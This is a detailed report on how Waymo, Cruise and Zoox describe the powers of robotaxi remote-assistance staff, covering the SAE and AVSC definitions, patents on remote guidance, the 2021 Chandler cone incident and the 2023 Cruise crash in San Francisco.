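# How Waymo, Cruise and Zoox describe the powers of their remote assistance staff

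## What remote assistance is and how it differs from remote driving

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver on board. Its automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, steers, brakes and monitors the road. Robotaxi companies employ people in distant offices, and the cars send them requests when the ADS cannot handle a situation alone, such as roadworks missing from the map or a lorry stopped in the only lane. Companies differ in what they allow these people to do in response, and this affects who is driving the car at that moment.

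Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and Zoox, owned by Amazon, operate robotaxis today. Cruise, a General Motors company, halted its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work.

### The definitions in SAE J3016

The vocabulary of remote assistance and remote driving comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), which also defines six levels of driving automation. Its definitions build on the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This task covers steering; speeding up and slowing down; detecting, classifying and responding to objects and events; planning manoeuvres; and using lights, horn and signals. It does not include choosing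 a destination or departure time. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means that the automated driving system (ADS) does the whole task within set limits of place and conditions, without relying on a human to take over.

The minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 system must be able to reach it on its own. Depending on the fault and the road, the car may leave the traffic lanes or stop in its own lane, so a car in a minimal risk condition can still block a street.

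Section 3.23 defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of "information or advice" by a remote human to a driverless vehicle, so that the trip can continue when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS performs the whole dynamic driving task even while a person is helping. The person may give it revised goals or tasks, but picking destinations and start times counts as dispatching, even if one employee does both jobs. In one of the standard's two examples, a car cannot get past unannounced roadworks, and a person supplies a new path around them. In the other, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and a person sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

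Section 3.24 defines remote driving as a person elsewhere performing part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear. The remote driver also watches the road, or completes that monitoring, and has authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed. SAE International avoids the word "teleoperation" because the literature uses it inconsistently.

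The phrase "part or all" makes it harder to distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. The standard lists classifying objects and planning manoeuvres as driving subtasks, yet a person classifies the object in the empty-bag example and supplies the path in the roadworks example. SAE International counts both as assistance because the ADS still performs the complete task, using the person's contribution as one input. Similarly, under the standard, a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign does not become the remote driver of the cars that receive the message. The comparison is imperfect, since the officer is changing the rule at that junction, whereas the person looking at the bag is reporting what is there.

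Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, disputes the classification. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he argues that someone who tells a robotaxi whether a traffic light is red is performing part of the driving. International rule-makers have also struggled to agree on definitions. A drafting proposal for UN guidance, listed on GlobalAutoRegs as *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would replace the working group's admission that it had reached no consensus. The new text would describe an ADS that needs support for "tactical functions" while still performing the entire driving task, which largely restates the problem. J3016 does not settle the matter in law either, since SAE International describes the standard's levels as technical rather than legal.

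### What the 2023 best practice adds

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) is an industry group run by an SAE affiliate. Its members must agree unanimously before it publishes a document, and companies follow its documents voluntarily, according to SAE Update's *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium navigates the future* (2024). Its November 2023 best practice describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle (AVSC, 2023). It also gives examples of events that may prompt a request for help and data a car might send, and offers suggestions on training.

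It also sets out a procedure in which the car collects sensor data, a trigger prompts a request, and the assistant responds. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* gives an example from the document. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where the car is not normally allowed to drive. The ADS recognises the markings but requests confirmation before following them. The assistant looks at the camera and sensor data and replies that the car may proceed.

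According to Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, AVSC also separates assistance to the ADS from remote driving, remote monitoring and dispatching, and separates all four from talking to customers, police, firefighters or other road users. One employee may hold several of these roles, so a description of "remote assistance" powers may not cover everything that employee can do.

The most disputed addition concerns safety. According to AutoVision News, the AVSC holds that remote driving is safety-critical but remote assistance is not, because assistants improve availability by getting cars unstuck and are not expected to notice a danger and intervene. Gerardo Interiano, an executive at Aurora, the driverless-truck company that led the work on the AVSC definitions, gives the same reading in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). He told Senator Edward Markey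 that under the best practice, the ADS alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely.

Researchers at the non-profit research organisation MITRE, who visited operations centres, are more cautious. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies develop, test and run remote assistance as safety-critical until enough evidence shows that it introduces no safety risk. Koopman praised the AVSC document in AutoVision News as useful and timely, but he rejects the conclusion that the industry draws from it. In his essay, the test is whether the remote person's decision can cause harm, even if that person has no steering wheel. He seems right to treat steering and the potential for harm as separate matters. AVSC assigns the duty of safe driving to the ADS, but that alone does not establish that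 a mistaken reply is harmless.

The consortium has since published guidance on training, qualification and human factors for remote assistants (AVSC, August 2026).

Companies use their own titles for the job. Waymo formerly called the function fleet response and now calls the workers Remote Assistance agents. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) describes a US-based group of these agents, the Event Response Team, which handles complex tasks such as coordinating with emergency services and managing the aftermath of a collision. In its letter to Senator Markey, Zoox calls its workers TeleGuidance tacticians. For Cruise, which had a remote operations centre in Arizona, this report uses the standard's general term, remote assistant.

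### Eight powers, from answering to driving

Suppose a driverless taxi on a street with one lane in each direction comes up behind a stationary lorry and can pass only by crossing the centre line into the oncoming lane. A person in an operations centre might have any of the following powers, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest by how far the person takes over decisions about the car's movement. The order is not a ranking of danger, since a wrong answer under the first power can do more harm than a sensible detour under the fifth.

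1. Answer a question. The car sends camera images and asks whether the lorry is waiting in traffic or has parked to unload. The assistant sees a lowered tail-lift and picks "parked" from a list. The ADS works out what to do about a parked lorry.

2. Mark a lane as closed. The assistant records the lane as blocked on the map that the ADS uses for planning. The closure is now a standing fact for this car. If the company shares it across the fleet, it also diverts taxis that never sent a request.

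3. Approve a manoeuvre. The ADS has already planned a way round the lorry, but the plan crosses the centre line, so the car waits and sends it for a yes or no. The assistant checks the view of the oncoming lane and confirms.

4. Draw a path. The ADS has no acceptable plan of its own. The assistant places a string of points on a screen, out around the lorry and back into the lane. The ADS still sets the speed and brakes for a cyclist, and it may find that it cannot follow the line. Rudin and colleagues put more responsibility on the assistant here than in an approval. Australia's transport reform body counts both as assistance: the National Transport Commission's *Automated vehicle safety reforms* includes plotting routes round an obstacle and assessing routes suggested to the assistant.

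5. Change the route. The assistant sends the taxi to the same address by another street, and nobody has to decide how to pass the lorry. This comes close to dispatching, though J3016 allows an assistant to revise the car's goals.

6. Order a stop or pull-over. The taxi has begun to pass when the assistant sees the lorry's load slipping and tells the car to reach a minimal risk condition. The ADS chooses the place and does the braking. J3016 expects a Level 4 system to do this when a user requests it, yet the order sits badly with a definition of remote assistance whose purpose is to keep a trip going. The British standards body is stricter. BSI (2023) excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance, and BSI includes safety-critical intervention in its definition of remote driving. On that vocabulary, an urgent stop order may make the assistant a remote driver.

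7. Move the car at crawling speed. The taxi has stopped halfway across the centre line and the ADS offers no way forward. The assistant commands it to creep a few metres out of the oncoming lane. If the person controls the steering and the braking in real time, J3016 would call this remote driving, however slow the car. If the person only permits a short movement while the ADS steers and watches for obstacles, a company has a fair case for calling it assistance. A low speed limits the harm but does not decide the label.

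8. Drive it. The person steers, accelerates and brakes past the lorry over a video link, watches for oncoming traffic and can overrule the ADS. A delay in the link now becomes a delay in the driving itself. Waymo and Zoox deny that their staff do this, while Tesla's letter to the same senator permits it as a last resort at low speed.

### Who starts, what the person sends, what the car refuses

A sentence like "our staff advise and the car drives" fits many of these arrangements, so a reader needs separate answers to three questions to learn which one a company has.

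Rudin and colleagues divide remote assistance into approval, input and request. In an approval, the car prompts the person and proposes options. In an input, the car prompts the person, who supplies an answer or a path. In a request, the person prompts the car, for instance to stop or to keep out of an area. Who can start the exchange matters most when the ADS is wrong but detects no uncertainty. If only the car can start it, a taxi that has mistaken a parked lorry for a queue of traffic may sit behind it for hours, and one that has made a more dangerous mistake will keep driving. Koopman told AutoVision News that the safety problem arises when a confused car fails to request help.

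Some centres assign each assistant a fixed set of cars to follow. Others put assistants in a queue, where the next free person takes the next request and must grasp the scene quickly from the sensor feeds. An assistant in a queue is unlikely to notice trouble in a car that has sent no request. Rudin and colleagues also report that developers describe assistance as happening while the car is completely stopped, but they point out that an order to stop has to reach a moving car.

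A remote assistant's "advice" can be anything from a one-word answer to a line drawn into the oncoming lane, and a company can truthfully deny that its staff steer while allowing them the first six powers on the list. Koopman's essay names some judgments that may be sent as advice: what a traffic signal is showing, what a hand gesture means, whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light, and whether a car may move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian.

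May Mobility, a smaller operator, told Senator Markey that its ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion from remote staff. The value of that power depends on what the ADS can check the suggestion against, which differs depending on whether staff suggest a path or supply a fact.

The assistant might carelessly draw a line around the lorry that clips its rear corner. The car's sensors measure the lorry's position independently, so the ADS can detect the overlap and reject the line. It can repeat the check as the car moves, and wait if a cyclist enters the gap.

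Suppose the lorry is actually waiting at a temporary traffic light round the bend, and the assistant answers "parked". The taxi requested help because its software could not tell the two cases apart, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. The oncoming lane is empty and the planned path is clear, so a collision check does not stop the taxi from pulling out. Then the light changes, the lorry moves off, and the taxi is in the wrong lane with traffic coming towards it. The ADS can still brake for vehicles it detects, but by then it has acted on the false answer.

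A collision check can miss a remote assistant's wrong answer about a traffic rule, because the path may be clear even when the rule forbids the vehicle to proceed. An empty junction is clear whether the light is red or green, and a stopped school bus may leave plenty of room to pass, as one did in Austin in January 2026. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) traces that case to a question about the bus's signals.

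Designers could give a car some ability to reject a remote assistant's factual answers. The ADS might weigh the reply against its own estimate, ask a second assistant, or stay put if the answers conflict. These checks take time, and weighing the reply works only where the car has its own evidence. A test showing that a car rejects paths through solid objects would reveal almost nothing about how it handles a confident wrong answer.

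## 2015 to 2021: Patents, first driverless permits and an early error in Arizona

A driverless car's ability to reject a bad suggestion from remote staff depends on the checks its engineers programmed. Google, where Waymo began, and Zoox both filed patents that describe such checks in detail. But a company can patent a design without building it, and patent drafters write broadly, so most sentences in these patents describe what a car "may" do. The patents are good evidence of what the engineers had thought of by a given date, but only weak evidence that cars on the road worked that way.

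### Google's designs for stuck and uncertain cars

A car first has to detect that it needs help. In *Detecting that an autonomous vehicle is in a stuck condition*, Herbach and Fairfield (2015) start with a car that has slowed below a threshold speed without detecting a traffic signal. The car's software then looks for a cause. In *Augmented trajectories for autonomous vehicles*, Herbach and Fairfield (2017) explain why a fixed timer, though simpler, works badly. A five-second timer would send alerts at red lights and in stop-and-go traffic, while a ten-minute timer would leave passengers waiting behind a double-parked car on an empty street. They instead make the timer's length depend on the cause. If the cause is still there when the timer runs out, the car signals an assistance centre.

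In the 2017 patent, a car is stuck when it cannot follow its planned trajectory without relaxing one of its constraints, such as "stay on the road" or "do not back up while on the road". The car sends the centre its position and a simplified picture of its surroundings, with nearby objects reduced to geometric shapes. The centre can request more, including photographs, video, sound and raw laser measurements. An expert, either a person or a computer system, then sends back a second trajectory that meets the first at one or more points. In another version, the car proposes the trajectory and the centre approves or modifies it, but the car does the driving in both versions.

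The second trajectory may ignore an object that the car had treated as an obstruction, for instance because the expert can see that it does not fully block the way. This helps when the car's software has drawn too large a shape around something harmless. It also weakens the car's collision check, because a trajectory through a detected object can pass only if the check ignores the object or applies looser limits.

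Herbach and Fairfield write that the car "may validate" the trajectory before following it, so the check is optional in the general description. Two of the patent's narrower claims include it. In claim 13, the car tests a modified trajectory against its sensor data and navigational constraints. In claim 14, the centre has also changed the constraints, and the car tests the trajectory against the changed set. For example, if an assistant lifts the rule against leaving the road and sends the car along the verge, the car can still reject a trajectory that runs into a wall. But it can no longer reject one for leaving the road, even if the assistant was wrong to lift the rule.

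A second group of Google designs covers cars that cannot confidently identify what their sensors detect. In *Remote assistance for an autonomous vehicle in low confidence situations* (Fairfield and Herbach, 2016), the car continuously updates a confidence level, which can be a probability between 0 and 1. The level may fall because bushes hide part of a junction, road markings are not where the map shows them, or a shape might be a pedestrian. If it falls below a threshold, the car requests help.

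The patent's main example is a fallen tree. The car sends live video and its own reconstruction of the scene, and the assistant compares the two on a screen that also shows the age of the data. The car might offer two options, to wait or to pass on the left. In the patent's first claim, the assistant selects one of the options the car proposed, so the car's request is a confirmation request in the form of a list. Elsewhere in the patent, the assistant may also propose a different manoeuvre, set a speed range, tell the car to drive more cautiously, identify an object, or mark which of several traffic lights the car should watch. The screen may also include preset orders such as "Stop immediately" and "Pull over soon". In the illustrated case, the assistant tells the car to turn around.

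Fairfield and Herbach also allow the car to verify a reply before acting on it. In their example, a reply arrives too late to be trusted, so the car sends a new request. This protects against correct answers that have gone out of date, but does not catch a wrong answer that arrives promptly.

*Assisted perception for autonomous vehicles* (Fairfield, Furman and Herbach, 2015) concentrated on objects that the car had detected with low confidence. After Google's car project became Waymo, *Remote assistance for autonomous vehicles in predetermined situations* (Fairfield, Furman and Herbach, 2019) covered requests triggered by certain listed situations. *Methods and systems for providing remote assistance to a stopped vehicle* (Dolgov and Herbach, 2021) added a "rewind mode" to inform the remote assistant. A way to look back would make sense, because an assistant who connects to a stopped car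 from a queue has not seen what led up to the stop.

### California's 2018 rule and the word "teleoperation"

By 2018, companies were preparing to test cars on public roads with nobody inside to take over. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles still need help from distant humans*, from December of that year, reported that California allowed testing without backup drivers only if the vehicles could be operated remotely.

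Read literally, that would require remote driving, but the regulation itself did not require it. The California DMV's driverless-testing rules, which took effect in April 2018, defined a remote operator as a person who has the right class of driving licence, is not in the driver's seat, engages and monitors the car, and can talk to its occupants over a communication link. The link also had to report the car's location and status. The definition allowed for remote operators who could perform the dynamic driving task or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but it required neither ability. A company whose staff could only advise a car could therefore qualify. Waymo received the first permit under these rules in October 2018, and Zoox and Cruise received theirs in the autumn of 2020.

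Axios listed GM Cruise and Zoox, along with Toyota and Nissan, among the companies that planned to use teleoperation, meaning remote control, "to some degree". It described Waymo separately, reporting that in uncertain situations the company's cars could contact a human for advice or default to a safe action. According to an editor's note, Axios later updated the story to clarify how Waymo's robotaxis interact with people.

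That division deserves little weight, because the story gives no detail about what staff at Cruise or Zoox would be able to do, and "to some degree" could cover anything from a rarely used joystick to a suggested path. Its one detailed example is Starsky Robotics, a lorry company whose system ran in three vehicles. Starsky's staff were remote drivers by any definition. They sat in an office with a steering wheel and pedals, drove each lorry from the depot to the motorway, and took over again at the exit. Axios also reported objections that mobile networks can lag at the wrong moment and that a driver hundreds of miles away may struggle to judge a complicated scene at short notice. It concluded that in most cases the vehicle would stop and wait for instructions.

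### Zoox's waypoint design, step by step

In June 2019, six months after that story, Zoox applied for a patent on a remote assistance system. *Vehicle Control and Guidance* (Caldwell, Gogna and colleagues, 2020; application US 2020/0409352) describes a remote assistant who places waypoints, which are positions on the road for the car to drive over. The car works out how to reach them, and nobody outside the car steers it.

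The engineers had in mind a car stuck because of its own rules for ordinary driving. These rules, called an operations protocol, may forbid it to cross a double yellow line or enter an oncoming lane. When a line of cones leaves no other way through, the software can't find a trajectory that satisfies the rules. The taxi behind the unloading lorry in the earlier example would be in the same position. A car in this situation can stop, switch on its hazard lights and request guidance, or it can send the request while still approaching the obstruction. If its own software finds a solution before anyone replies, the car may withdraw the request and carry on.

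Before the assistant can guide the car, the remote computer checks whether conditions allow it. The application gives example thresholds: the car is travelling below 15 miles per hour, at least four cameras work, the connection delay is no more than 300 milliseconds, and the car reports no faults in systems such as steering. If a condition isn't met, the computer can block the assistant's controls, and the car then holds its position or pulls over. This can also happen during a manoeuvre if the connection deteriorates.

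If the conditions hold, the assistant sees the camera views and a computer-generated picture of the scene from above. The assistant clicks on the overhead picture to set a waypoint's position, then moves the cursor again to set its orientation, the direction the car should face when it gets there. Orientation matters because the car may have to stop at that point. If it stops partly in the oncoming lane, it takes up less of that lane when it is parallel to it.

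The screen may reject the assistant's waypoints if they fall outside a corridor between the detected obstacles, require too sharp a turn for the car, or are too far from the previous waypoint. One sample limit on that distance is 7 metres. Passing a lorry might take 30 metres of driving, which would require at least five waypoints at that spacing. The car can receive them one at a time or in a group.

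The car then validates each waypoint, even though the remote computer may already have done so. Caldwell and colleagues describe three sets of tests:

- The safety protocol covers the surroundings and the movement. The waypoint must lie on a drivable surface, for example at least half a car's width from the edge, and the car must keep set distances from fixed and moving objects and stay within a maximum rate of turn.
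- The remote guidance protocol contains limits that apply while the car is under guidance. They include how far it may stray from the line between two waypoints and when it must yield.
- The kinematic check asks whether the car can physically get from where it is to the waypoint and arrive facing the right way.

Once a waypoint is accepted, the car computes its own trajectory. The assistant's screen may join the points with straight lines, but the car's path curves according to its steering and the orientation at each point. The software can treat a waypoint as a constraint, so that the car must pass through it at the given angle. It can instead apply a penalty for ending up away from the point or facing another way, which the planner weighs against its other objectives, so the car can miss the point slightly. The car also sets its speed, under a cap such as 15 miles per hour, and slows further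 where the scene requires it. In the application's school-zone example, it drives at no more than 7 miles per hour.

Validation continues after the car sets off. The car may recheck its surroundings every tenth of a second, and it yields if a pedestrian's predicted path crosses its own. An accepted waypoint therefore permits the car to try to reach a place, but the car can suspend the attempt at any moment.

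When a waypoint fails validation, the car rejects it. If the car has not yet moved, it stays put. If it is already following guidance, it stops at the last valid waypoint. It may send the assistant the reason, for instance that the point is too close to a concrete barrier, and the assistant can place another. The car also stops at a valid waypoint if nothing further has arrived, but it drives on without a pause if the next point arrives and passes validation in time. Stopping is a sensible default on a link that may drop, though the car could stop in the middle of the wrong lane.

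The assistant can also order a hold, which stops the car or keeps it stopped until the assistant releases it. A separate signal ends the guidance once the car has passed the obstruction or can again plan a permissible trajectory. The car then returns to its normal path, or takes a new route if the old one is closed. Of the eight powers described earlier, the design combines drawing a path, changing the route and ordering a stop.

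The value of the car's veto depends on the difference between the safety protocol and the operations protocol. The rule against entering the oncoming lane belongs to the operations protocol, which is what made the car request help. A waypoint in that lane breaks the rule but can still pass validation, because it lies on a drivable surface with enough room around it. Some traffic rules still apply under the guidance protocol, such as giving way at junctions and traffic lights. But the assistant judges whether it is appropriate to cross the line, and validation does not test that judgment.

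Caldwell and colleagues reduce the danger of such a mistake by keeping the steps short. In one of their examples, the car drives to the first waypoint and detects an object that the obstruction had hidden. The assistant can then see the object when placing the second and third waypoints. They could not have seen it if they had drawn the whole path at the start.

Zoox later built a similar system. Its job advertisement *Senior/Staff Motion Planning Engineer, Teleguidance*, online in May 2025, sought an engineer to integrate remote operators' guidance into the car's planning software. This supports the general arrangement, in which people contribute and the car plans, but does not establish that Zoox put the three sets of tests into service as the application describes them.

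### Chandler, May 2021

The first widely reported mistake by a Waymo remote assistant became known because a passenger was filming. Joel Johnson, who had taken well over a hundred Waymo trips and posted videos of many of them, was riding alone in a driverless van in Chandler, Arizona. The van had to turn right onto a multi-lane road where cones closed a lane.

The van stopped at the junction and waited a while before turning, then stopped again, blocking part of a lane. According to *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*, a CNN Business report carried by ABC 17 News, it stayed there for four minutes and then backed up slightly, blocking more of the road. Other drivers crossed a double yellow line to get past. A construction crew removed a cone from in front of the van, but it still did not move.

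A Waymo worker was telling Johnson through the van's audio system that roadside assistance was on its way when the van drove off. "Are we moving?" the worker asked. The van stopped among more cones further along, then drove off again for a short distance when a roadside worker approached. That worker eventually got in and drove Johnson to his destination, about 20 minutes late. In BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help*, the roadside team was already arriving when the van first drove off, while in CNN's account the team was still on the way.

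Waymo confirmed that its staff had made a mistake. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Goes Rogue, Blocking Traffic & Evading Capture* (2021) reported that the company gave Johnson a statement to accompany his video. Waymo sent the press the same account. In the version Autoblog (2021) printed, the car detected an unusual situation in a long work zone and requested a Fleet Response specialist's attention. The team then "provided incorrect guidance", which made it hard for the car to resume its intended route. Waymo told CNN Business that an employee's guidance to revise the car's trajectory had been "improper", and declined to elaborate.

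By Waymo's own account, the remote assistant gave the van wrong guidance about where to go, and this affected the van's progress. The software must have used at least some of the guidance, because a van that discarded it would not have had that difficulty. Waymo did not explain whether the assistant drew a path, picked an option or changed the route, or whether the van checked the guidance before using it. The video is independent evidence of how the van moved, but all the evidence about the remote exchange comes from Waymo.

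Waymo still maintained that employees cannot control a car remotely and can only offer suggestions, according to Engadget's *Waymo had to rescue an autonomous van*. Nothing in the episode contradicts that, but a suggestion was enough to leave a van across a traffic lane.

The company told the BBC that the van had operated safely until help arrived. The reports support this in the narrow sense that the van hit nothing. But a stationary van that makes other drivers cross a double yellow line puts them at risk, even when its own collision checks are working perfectly. Checks like those in the Google and Zoox patents might not have caught the error either, because a position can be on the road, clear of every cone and within the van's turning circle, and still be a bad place for the van to end up.

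The patents suggest how a car could drive away from the people sent to help it. In Herbach and Fairfield's design, a car that has requested help and then starts moving again can determine that it is no longer stuck and cancel the request. In the Zoox application, a car that finds its own solution may proceed without notifying the centre. Both rules save time when a road clears by itself, but they are a nuisance when somebody is already walking towards the car to take the wheel. Waymo has not confirmed that anything of this kind happened in Chandler, but the worker's surprise is consistent with the van following one plan while the people responsible for it followed another.

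Critics at the time were more troubled by how Waymo handled the error than by the error itself. The blog post *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation* accepts that remote operators will occasionally give wrong instructions, and says the real failure was Waymo's inability to recover gracefully. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of South Carolina, told CNN Business that he saw poor coordination between the van, the remote worker and the team on the ground. He was surprised that nobody had ordered the van to stay where it was until roadside assistance could take over. A patent filed by Google seven years earlier had included a "Stop immediately" option on the remote assistant's screen. Waymo's statement mentioned an improved "operational process" but did not specify whether it included a way to keep a stranded car still.

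## 2022 to 2024: Cruise's account before and after the San Francisco crash

In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it, without waiting for an answer from Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona. The stranded van in Chandler had also acted without an order from a person when it stayed where it was, but the Cruise case was far more serious.

### How Cruise planned for a car to stop

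In its safety report of November 2022, Cruise ranked the faults that a car might detect in its own hardware or software. Cruise (2024) later filed a copy of the ranking with the CPUC, inside an engineering study of the crash. It has five "degraded states":

1. The fault is harmless for now, and the car finishes its shift.
2. The car completes its trip, under stricter driving limits if necessary, and returns to base for repair.
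3. The fault puts normal driving at risk. The car pulls over at the side of the road, parks and switches on its hazard lights.
4. The car loses part of its main driving functions. A backup slows it gradually and steers it away from high-risk places such as junctions.
5. The car loses all its main driving functions and stops quickly in its lane.

The ADS handles all five states without remote assistants, and in the last three, a field team collects the car. But the ranking covers only faults, so it leaves open what an assistant could tell a working car to do at a closed road and whether the car could refuse.

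In December 2022, Cruise (2022) asked the CPUC to let its driverless passenger service run at all hours and at up to 35 mph, with an initial fleet of 100 cars. Less than a year later, Cruise had about 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco.

By then, groups of Cruise cars had stalled on the city's streets. In June 2022, several stopped on Gough Street and blocked it. In August 2023, others stopped in North Beach. Reports at the time attributed both stalls to lost connections, and Cruise blamed the second on mobile networks congested by a music festival.

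A car that loses its link and stops has braked without help, so the stalls are not evidence that remote staff were driving. They do suggest that the cars needed the link to start moving again. Each car may have been waiting for a person to answer a question, or Cruise may not have let its cars drive without a connection, even on streets the software could have handled. A driver stuck behind them could not tell which. Either way, one network fault can strand many cars at once, whereas an assistant's wrong answer usually affects only one.

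Some blockages had causes other than a lost connection. Fortune (2023) reported that five Waymo cars blocked traffic after fog disoriented them, and that the San Francisco County Transportation Authority had complained about robotaxis making long, unexpected stops in the middle of streets.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 pm, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and the Nissan's driver fled.

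Nearly all the public detail about the car and the remote staff comes from two reviews that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and its owner General Motors, examined Cruise's dealings with regulators. It collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Exponent relied on material from Cruise and did not guarantee that the material was complete. Cruise also released the analysis with heavy redactions, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out (Stanford CIS, 2024). The redactions cover most of the technical account of how the car responded after the impact.

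The unredacted summary still explains why the car moved again. After a collision, the software chose a response based partly on the type of object involved and partly on where the object had touched the car. It put motor vehicles and other large objects in one group and treated everything else, identified or not, as a vulnerable road user. The software had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian moments before the impact, but this didn't change its response, because it treated unidentified objects the same way as pedestrians.

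The car's mistake about her position did affect its response. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the neighbouring lane, so the software classified the impact as a side collision. This triggered a milder response than the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal collision. In this response, called an "outermost lane stop", the car looks for a place to stop at the edge of the road. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had that lane's edge wrongly labelled, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on.

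Exponent timed each event from the moment the Cruise car touched the woman:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to its first stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again, and reaches 7.7 mph |
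| 3.8 | The traction control system reacts, because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the car into a degraded state, and it begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet from its first stop |

The car would have had to start braking the moment she landed to avoid hitting her. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. But it judged that an alert driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have made the second movement without finding out what it was.

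The car's first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second, too short for a remote assistant to look at a picture and approve the next movement. Koopman likewise says the car sent a crash alert to the operations centre but began to pull over without waiting for a reply. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet or a full block in search of a place to pull over. This car stopped itself after 20 feet because the woman's body was interfering with a wheel.

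One sentence in Quinn Emanuel's report appears to contradict this, but it is probably a mistake by the lawyers. It paraphrases an explanation of the second movement that Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, prepared for a meeting with NHTSA. According to the paraphrase, Cruise's remote assistance team had characterised the crash as a minor collision, and the car had pulled over as a result. If that were right, a human misjudgment would have set off the dragging. But Luu, a technology blogger who published notes on the report, transcribed the meeting notes that the paraphrase relies on. In them, Wood attributes the movement to a collision response "detected as a minor collision" and does not mention remote assistance. Exponent's timings also indicate that a person would not have had time to make that judgment.

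### What the remote assistants saw

Fortune (2024) described Cruise's control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, where agents paid by the hour monitored the fleet around the clock from cubicles with three screens each. By the time a three-second video of the crash reached them, the car had already misjudged the collision and begun to pull over. Luu's notes describe the video as a low-resolution clip with sound and four camera views, covering the three seconds immediately after the impact. If it began at the moment of impact, roughly the last 1.2 seconds would have shown the car moving again.

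On 10 and 12 October, two assistants told a Cruise interviewer what they remembered. One had seen the car "already pulling over to the side", which fits that timing. The other remembered the pedestrian being "flung onto hood of AV" and said that you could see and hear the bumps. The sounds are plausible, since the clip had audio. But according to Exponent's reconstruction, the pedestrian went over the Nissan's bonnet and roof and was already on the road when the Cruise car reached her. The assistant may have seen a longer recording or mixed up the two cars, or the interviewer may have written the account down wrongly.

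Nobody outside Cruise has tested either account. Cruise's investigators at Quinn Emanuel learned of the two assistants, the most useful witnesses, only after mass redundancies on 14 December, when the company had already lost touch with them. One declined an interview and the other did not respond. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) put the cuts at 24% of Cruise's employees.

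Cruise's internal messages also seem to conflict on whether anyone in Arizona was connected to the car while it was moving. At 3:45 the next morning, Wood told colleagues that "in the 1st RA [remote assistance] Session" the car could be seen stopped beside the Nissan and then driving one or two car lengths further. At 6:25, the chief operating officer, Gil West, wrote that the car had moved "before RA connection". The two messages, both reproduced by Luu, may be compatible, because the session's recording could have started before a person joined it. If they are not, one of the two men was wrong, and the published evidence does not show which.

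West added that the car had been looking for a place to pull over "before e-stop hit". West probably meant the car's automatic stop rather than an emergency stop button pressed by somebody in Scottsdale, because Exponent traced the final stop to the mismatch in wheel rotation.

A button that let remote assistants stop the car might not have helped much. Cruise later told CNBC (2023) that staff answered more than 98% of remote assistance sessions within three seconds. Suppose the car sent its alert at the moment of impact and an assistant answered three seconds later. Exponent uses a reaction time of two to three seconds for drivers facing an unexpected hazard at night. An assistant who reacted that fast would have sent a stop order five to six seconds after the impact, even with no network delay. The car began its own final stop at 5.8 seconds, so even on these favorable assumptions, the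 button would have shortened the dragging by a second at most.

The car would have avoided the dragging if it had stayed put until somebody had looked and given it the right answer. Koopman imagines a case in which the car waited, but an assistant told it that it could pull over and then ignored the signs that it was dragging somebody. He thinks few people would hold that assistant completely blameless. The case is hypothetical, but the risk of a wrong answer was real if the assistant had only three seconds of blurry video to go on. The example also makes it harder to accept the AVSC's view that remote assistance is not safety-critical, because the most obvious way to prevent the dragging would give a remote assistant a decision on which a life might depend.

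### Talking to the rescuers, and to NHTSA

After the car stopped, emergency crews arrived within minutes and spoke to Cruise's remote assistants. In the AVSC's terms, the assistants were now dealing with the authorities rather than assisting the ADS. In a partial transcript that Quinn Emanuel obtained, the crews repeatedly told the assistants to disable the car, power it down, keep it in park and make sure it would not move. Firefighters then used heavy rescue tools to free the woman. The crews evidently believed that somebody in Arizona could immobilise the car, but the law firm's summary does not include what the assistants did in response, so it is weak evidence that they had this power.

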